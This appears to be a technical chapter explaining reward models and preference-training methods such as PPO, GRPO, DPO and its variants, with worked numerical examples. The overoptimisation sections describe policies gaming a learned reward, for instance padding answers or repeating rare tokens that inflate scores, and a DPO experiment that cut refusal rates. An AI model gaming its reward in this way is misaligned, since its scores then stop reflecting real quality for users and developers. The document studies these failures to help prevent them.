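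The benchmark was much less informative about training results. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, roughly matching the 60.3 average of a model trained with DPO on the same preference data. But some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had been trained from a different model than the policy had, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tülu. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train a reward model from their own model, instead of downloading the top one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found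 that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers part of an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also needs the scores to differ noticeably among answers the policy is likely to give. The paper calls this spread the *reward variance*. Suppose a reward model gives the valve, sponge and washer answers 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and gives gibberish −1. It ranks every pair correctly. Yet a policy that never writes gibberish receives almost the same score for everything, so it hardly changes. A weaker policy that often writes gibberish would learn quickly from the same reward model.

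The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores. Shrinking the gaps between scores a hundredfold cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000 and makes this minimum time about 22 times longer.

A more surprising theorem shows that, for a simplified policy in which every output has its own adjustable probability, training can be far slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong. With $N$ possible outputs, the inaccurate model in the proof has an accuracy of at most $2/N$. A model has exactly this accuracy if it ranks one output correctly against all the others and reverses every other pair. If that output is the best answer, training can still move the policy towards it. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters,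 a learned reward sometimes gave better results than the true reward because its scores were more spread out.

Experiments with simulated robots are further evidence that a reward model can work for one policy and fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze reward models that had been used to train one simulated runner, then used them to train a second runner from scratch. When the first runner trained longer between batches of comparisons, it ran better but the second runner did worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons then showed mostly good running, so the reward model learned little about how to score a beginner's attempts.

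### Proximal policy optimisation

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, one token at a time.
2. The reward model scores the finished answer.
3. At each token, the software subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward. Over a whole answer, these deductions average out to the KL penalty.
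4. A *value network* predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Comparing its predictions with the actual reward gives each token an *advantage*, which is positive if things turned out better than expected.
5. The software raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, within a limit.

The limit in the last step gives the algorithm its name. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and $A$ is its advantage, then PPO maximises the average of

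$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. Take a token with a probability of 0.10, an advantage of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The objective rises until the token's probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so there is no reason to go further on the evidence of this one answer. With an advantage of −1, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08.

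This limit restricts how far the policy can move from the version that generated the latest answers. Hundreds of small steps can still take it far from the reference policy, and only the KL penalty penalizes that total distance.

Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, then 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. After PPO, the policy did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. They reduced this decline by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which made little difference to the labellers' preferences.

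The labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a few worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. These figures measure the combined effect of imitation and preference training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to PPO.

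### Comparing each answer with its group

The value network is an expensive part of PPO. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to predict a value at every token even though the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
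2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer.
4. The policy updates with the same limit as in PPO. The KL penalty goes directly into the objective instead of into the rewards.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/4} \approx 0.71$. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Subtracting the average removes arbitrary offsets in scores between prompts.

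A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that a trivial difference in scores can count as much as a large one. Scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01 also give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four scores are equal, the group gives no training signal. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with the others in its group.

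DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question, $\beta = 0.04$ and about 144,000 mathematics questions. Training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. DeepSeekMath updated the policy only once after each batch of answers, when the new and old probabilities are still identical, so $\rho$ is 1 and the limit has no effect.

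### Learned scores and automatic checks

GRPO needs only a score for each answer, which can come from a reward model or an automatic check. DeepSeekMath uses a learned reward model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, uses a rule-based check of the final answer. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

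Because the software rescales each group separately, a developer can put checkable problems and open-ended requests in the same batch without matching their scales. Adding a preference score to a check on the same answer is harder, because the developer has to decide how much weight to give style relative to correctness. Too much weight on style could let an attractive wrong answer beat a plain right one. Running the two kinds of training one after the other, which Lambert describes as common, avoids choosing a weight, although the later stage can undo some of the earlier training.

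The KL penalty also matters less when a program can check the final answer against a known solution, because that check stays reliable as the policy's answers change, whereas a reward model becomes less trustworthy. The main reasons to keep it are then its other benefits, such as preserving variety. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps the penalty in its version of GRPO, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves it out.

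### Picking the best and imitating it

The simplest way to use a reward model needs no reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n* selection, the policy generates $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Doing this for every user request multiplies the computation spent on generation by $n$. A developer can instead do it once on a set of training prompts, then train the policy to imitate the selected answers, using the same next-token loss as in instruction tuning. Researchers call this *best-of-n distillation*. Ideally, the trained policy can produce the kind of answer in one attempt that previously took $n$.

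We can calculate how far selection moves the policy. For any answer, let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's samples that score lower. If there are no ties, a random sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The winner of $n$ samples has a probability density of $nu^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ samples can win and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. The KL divergence is the winner's average value of $\log(nu^{n-1})$. Since the winner's average $\log u$ is $-1/n$, this gives

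$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 8$, this is $2.08 - 0.875 = 1.20$ nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. It is 3.2 nats for $n = 64$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, so each further increase in divergence from the starting policy requires many more samples.

These figures are maximums, because ties and repeated answers reduce the distance. If the policy gives the three tap answers with equal probability, best-of-8 returns the valve answer 96% of the time, and the distance is 0.93 nats. The bound covers only the selected answers. A network trained to imitate them copies them imperfectly, and its answers to other prompts may change in ways the formula doesn't include.

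Distillation is easier to run than PPO or GRPO, but it discards information. It treats narrow and clear winners alike, and the policy never learns from the losing answers.

### When the score rises and quality falls

All these methods assume that a higher score means a better answer. Beyond some point this often stops being true, and the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is called *overoptimisation*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

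Measuring overoptimization with people would take an enormous number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a *gold reward model*, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for each proxy's score, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

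*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The square root is natural because KL grows with the square of a small change. If a policy starts out choosing between two answers equally often, shifting to 55% and 45% gives a KL of 0.005 nats, while shifting twice as far, to 60% and 40%, gives 0.020. The second shift has four times the KL of the first but only about twice the $d$.

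Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, they are

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ describes how fast quality improves at the start, and $b$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and falls back to its starting level at $d = 5$.

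The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores.

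KL distances are not comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same quality, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the quality curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

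Selecting answers for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of eight answers then has an average score of 2.01 but an average true quality of only 1.01, because half of the apparent gain is error. In general, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score.

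Luck of this kind makes the reward model's scores too high but doesn't make answers worse. If it were the only problem, quality would keep rising, just more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and training will then push the policy towards answers so long that nobody would want them. The comparisons can't correct this mistake because the judges never saw answers that long.

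The optimiser raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, even when the score is a mistake. A mistakenly low score does less harm because the policy loses only one good answer among many. The typical results Lambert gives are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to trigger high scores.

### Bigger scorers and more data

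Larger reward models help. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the coefficient $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so quality peaked higher and at a greater distance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters had little effect on the distance at which quality peaked or on the gap between proxy and gold scores, though the larger policy started out better and gained less.

More comparisons also help, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, while making four passes over the same data brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass can help, and eight of their eighteen best reward models had one, so repetition may be worth testing, but it doesn't replace new judgments.

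Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now offer one. If the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, they prove that the average improvement cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit explains why quality initially rises with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. At the 1.20 nats of best-of-8, it allows an improvement of $1.55s$, and picking the best of eight with a perfect scorer achieves $1.42s$.

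The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. The largest of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number, so increasing $pM$ from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling only from $4.45s$ to $4.94s$. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 0.7 nats each time that number doubles. It doesn't give the budget's absolute size, because nobody can measure $p$ directly.

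To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ in particular, although that curve did fit significantly better for the larger proxies.

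The experiment held the number of comparisons per prompt at 300, so its smallest dataset covered two prompts and its largest 1,000. Part of the benefit may therefore come from variety in the prompts. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't rule out faster progress with the selection methods described earlier, which use past verdicts to choose the next comparisons.

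### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can stop at the peak. The developer can't find the peak from the training reward, because it keeps climbing even as quality falls. Finding it takes a separate measure, such as new human comparisons between saved versions of the policy.

The KL penalty is a less direct way of stopping early. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty made the policy settle sooner. It also allowed a higher proxy score for the same gold score, which would make the reward model look more trustworthy than it was. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

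Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that, with a single reward model and 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, they needed a penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

### Asking several reward models

Their alternative was an *ensemble* of five reward models trained on the same comparisons, but with different random starting weights in the last layer and the data in a different order. When the models disagree, the score may be unreliable. Asghari and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to choose pairs for judging.

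The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the variance. Suppose that all five give the valve answer 0.5, while one gives some strange new answer 3 and the other four give it 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined scores are:

| Answer | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
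| Strange answer | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |

The mean still rewards the strange answer for fooling one reward model. The other two rules favour the valve.

The experiments matched this reasoning. In the main tests, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 44-million-parameter proxies. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Ensembles still helped when the researchers used larger reward models or more data, so they can add to the benefit of those remedies.

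PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ was enough, a twentieth of the strength needed with a single reward model, and it didn't noticeably reduce performance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also recommends combining the two methods. It argues that limiting the policy's drift doesn't make an unreliable score reliable, and that even an adjusted score will fail if optimisation is unlimited.

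An ensemble detects an error only when its members disagree. The five reward models shared a pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, so they would all learn any consistent mistake the judges made, and their agreement would make the mistake look safe. The gold-model experiments can't reveal this problem because their judge is correct by definition.

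## Training directly on the comparisons

PPO keeps up to four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model or value network, and without generating any answers during training. Their method, DPO, optimises the same KL-penalised objective as PPO, but uses a loss much like the one used to train a reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment, because it is simple and efficient.

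### From the ideal update to a loss

The formula for the ideal update gives the best policy for a known set of scores. DPO uses the same formula in reverse, to find the scores for which a given policy would be the best one. The derivation has four steps:

1. Start from the ideal policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the score: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \dfrac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
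3. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody could calculate, cancels.
4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and adjust its weights to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The numbers in the tap example match the algebra. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal update raised the probability of the valve answer from 0.333 to 0.665 and lowered that of the sponge answer from 0.333 to 0.245. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.69 and −0.31. They differ by 1, the gap between the original scores of 1 and 0.

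Write $\ell^+$ for the winner's log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $\ell^-$ for the loser's. The DPO loss for one comparison is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell^+ - \ell^-)\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\ell$ in place of the score, so the policy doubles as its own reward model.

The gradient pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal weight. This weight is proportional to $\sigma(\beta(\ell^- - \ell^+))$, the probability of the wrong ranking under the policy's implicit scores. That probability is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical. It is small for pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin, so they have little effect, as in reward-model training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

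### How a winner can lose probability

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the judge prefers the valve answer to the sponge answer. After some training, the valve answer's log-ratio is +0.5 and the sponge answer's is −0.5. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1) = 0.644$, down from 0.693 at the start. Log-ratios of −2 and −3 also differ by 1, so they give the same loss. If A, B and C are the only possible answers and start out equally likely, the probabilities are:

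| | Valve (winner) | Sponge (loser) | Washers (never compared) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.693 |
| Log-ratios +0.5 and −0.5 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 0.644 |
| Log-ratios −2 and −3 | 5% | 2% | 94% | 0.644 |

In the last row, the policy nearly always gives the worst answer. Comparisons that included the washer answer would rule this out, but a real prompt has countless possible outputs and usually only one pair to compare.

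In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of winning answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that winning and losing answers both become much less likely on held-out test data, not just on the training pairs.

To study the problem in its simplest form, Razin and colleagues trained a model with DPO on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

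| Model | Preferred pair | Probability of the preferred word | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. A shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer.

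A DPO step on one pair can make the winner less likely, because a change to a network's internal state affects every word at once. If each answer had its own separately adjustable probability, the step would always make the winner more likely. Imagine that a network places words on a single line from agreement to denial, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +0.5, towards agreement. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. Actual networks use thousands of dimensions, but the analysis by Razin and colleagues has the same structure, in which a word gains in proportion to how well its vector aligns with the difference between the winner's vector and the loser's.

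For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the winner and the loser. The score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$, and higher values predict more displacement. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. Winners lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

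### Training that made a model less safe

Displacement matters most when the answers that gain probability are harmful. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model ranked refusals higher. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test requests were similar.

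They tested three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting for length. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates the most. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.
- **An imitation term.** Adding $-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ to the loss rewards the winner's own probability. This also prevented the drop, but refusals rose less than with filtering.
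- **Different answers.** Human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement.

A winning answer's probability can fall even when training is working properly. The ideal update lowers the sponge answer from 33% to 24% because, although it beats the washer answer, it loses to the valve answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in general, a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer's true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy, and lowers it otherwise. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement there may usually be harmless. A developer can check by tracking the winners' log-probabilities during training and then reading what the model writes instead.

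### When verdicts are nearly certain

If all the votes on a pair favor the same output, they imply an infinite score gap. The DPO loss on that pair therefore keeps falling as the rejected output's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Such pairs are common in practice, because a pair with only one recorded vote counts as unanimous.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the difficulty to the assumption that scores can stand in for preferences. Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), maximises the policy's average probability of beating an answer from some fixed policy, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous verdicts have a limited effect. The loss is

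$$\Big(\ell^+ - \ell^- - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The target comes from a simple case in which the fixed policy gives each of two answers half the time and one always beats the other. Against an answer drawn from that policy, the better answer wins with probability 0.75, counting a match against itself as half a win, and the worse one wins with probability 0.25. The target is the difference, 0.5, divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when the winner is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely relative to the loser as it was under the reference, and it rises again beyond that point.

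IPO still has two weaknesses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that it controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Log-ratios of −2 for the winner and −7 for the loser give zero loss at $\beta = 0.1$, so displacement remains possible, and Razin and colleagues observed it with IPO as well. The fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the loser's log-probability under the reference exceeds the winner's by more than the target, a policy with zero loss still gives the loser the higher probability. This can easily happen with long answers, because small differences per token add up.

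### Ratings without pairs

DPO and IPO need two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer, and companies can collect far more of these ratings than comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* for such data. The name refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually give losses more weight.

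KTO's reference point, $z$, is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. An answer's loss depends on its label:

$$\text{good: } \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z))\big] \qquad \text{bad: } \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - \ell))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's log-ratio, and the developer chooses the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. The loss falls when a good answer's log-ratio rises above $z$ or a bad answer's falls below it. Because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, an answer whose log-ratio is far from $z$ has little further influence.

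To train with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split DPO's pairs into separate good and bad examples, discarding the information about which answers were compared. KTO still matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. In another test, they trained models with an offline version of PPO, using a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. This did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, though it was sensitive to its settings.

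KTO's formula offers little protection against displacement when $\beta$ is small, even though it judges each answer against a baseline. With $\beta = 0.1$, equal weights of 1 and $z = 0$, the good and bad answers' losses add up to 0.975 whether the earlier log-ratios are +0.5 and −0.5 or −2 and −3, because the logistic curve is almost straight over this range. Unequal weights or unequal numbers of good and bad examples would change the balance. Razin and colleagues leave open whether KTO causes displacement in practice.

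### Losses without a reference policy

DPO's implicit score measures change from the reference, so a winner can have the better score while the loser remains more probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a winner with the higher average log-probability per token. Their loss uses that average directly:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{b}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{b}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

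Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $b$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winner should lead. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. A 10-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token totals −10, while a 100-token answer averaging −0.8 totals −80. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

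SimPO has no KL penalty, but Meng and colleagues report that a low learning rate and varied training data keep the policy fairly close to its starting point. Both are good practices, but neither sets a limit on the policy's movement that a developer can adjust. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) objects that SimPO's margin keeps pushing strongly even when the winner is already more likely than the loser, which makes the model more confident whether or not the winner is true. DPO's push also never quite reaches zero, so the two methods differ in degree.

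ORPO, short for odds-ratio preference optimisation, also drops the reference and merges instruction tuning with preference training:

$$-\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{1-p(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{1-p(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so ORPO also corrects for length. The first term trains the model to imitate the winner, which counteracts displacement. The second term widens the gap in odds between winner and loser, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

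Meng and colleagues compared these losses on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | What it changes | Base model after instruction tuning | Mistral's own chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Limits the effect of certain verdicts | 11.8% | 20.3% |
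| KTO | Needs no pairs | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | No reference; imitates winners | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | No reference; length correction and margin | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Changing the random seed can shift a score by 3 to 4 points. SimPO's lead over DPO is larger than that, but the gaps between DPO, KTO and ORPO are not. The researchers tuned every method, but they had developed SimPO themselves. On Arena-Hard, the chat model scored 21.0% with SimPO and 22.6% with CPO, a similar loss that also uses no reference model but adds an imitation term.

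### Turning DPO into a loop

The original procedure trains the model once, on labelled answers from the reference policy. If the answers came from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference to imitate the preferred answers, so that it starts closer to the data. In the iterative version, the developer repeats the round of generating, comparing and training, each time collecting new answers from the current policy and training on them with the DPO loss. Before each new round, the developer either keeps the old reference or replaces it with the latest policy.

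This choice changes what $\beta$ means. Suppose each round reaches the ideal update exactly. If the reference stays fixed at $\beta = 1$, the valve answer remains at 67% however many rounds follow. If the developer resets the reference, a second round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and the valve answer rises to 87%. That is what one round at $\beta = 0.5$ would give. In general, $n$ rounds with resets equal one round with a penalty of $\beta/n$, so resetting gradually removes the brake. It also allows the policy to keep improving when $\beta$ was too cautious. With a fixed reference, later rounds can still help by correcting errors from limited data. (The long-run effects, and the value of fresh samples as such, come later.)

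*LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to answer legal questions, resetting the reference every round. It uses the small model's own answers only to find its mistakes. An auditing model turns each mistake into a general instruction, such as to ignore a time limit. A stronger model then writes two answers, a flawed one that follows the instruction and a corrected one. The researchers keep the pairs for which the small model is more confident in the flawed answer. The stronger model can rank these pairs correctly but the small model can't, a combination that seemed promising in the research on selecting pairs.

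With Qwen3-30B as the teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about consumer contracts rose from 79% to 96%. Part of this gain may come from the first round, in which the model also imitated the corrected answers. The teacher writes both answers in every pair, so the example shows that a loop can adapt to the current policy without training on that policy's outputs.

### When DPO and reward-model training are equivalent

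In theory, DPO loses nothing by skipping the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can represent any set of scores, apart from a constant for each prompt, which makes no difference. Both methods produce the same policy if the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons cover all the answers, optimisation is exact, and the networks are flexible enough to represent the solution.

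Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, relax the requirement for flexible networks. They compare the best policy that each method can reach with unlimited data:

| | Policy network can represent the ideal policy | Policy network can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true scores** | Equal | Reward-model training is at least as good |
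| **Reward model can't** | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model is good but the policy network is limited, reinforcement learning finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit scores best fit the comparisons, which may not be the one that earns the most reward. When the reward model is poor but the policy network is capable, DPO avoids the information loss from fitting a separate reward model.

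They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the truth and an online version of DPO. Reinforcement learning with the true scorer beat DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers. DPO won when they trained the whole policy but used a weak reward model, and also when both the policy and the reward model were weak. The models are tiny by current standards, but the researchers point to several larger studies with matching results. They also suggest that DPO's advantage over PPO in the original DPO paper partly reflects a weak reward model.

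### Why they differ in practice

With limited data, the two methods can give different results even when both networks are flexible enough. A reward model only has to score finished answers. But the probability a policy gives to "Close" as the first word has to reflect the quality of every answer that might follow, and how likely the reference policy is to continue with each. Shi and colleagues show that this can make a simple preference complicated to learn.

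In the paper's example, an answer has two tokens and $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect its score. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires an estimator designed to look for a few important features, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't use one. Still, in the paper's experiments with GPT-2 Large, which used ordinary training on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO did, and its advantage was clearest with little data.

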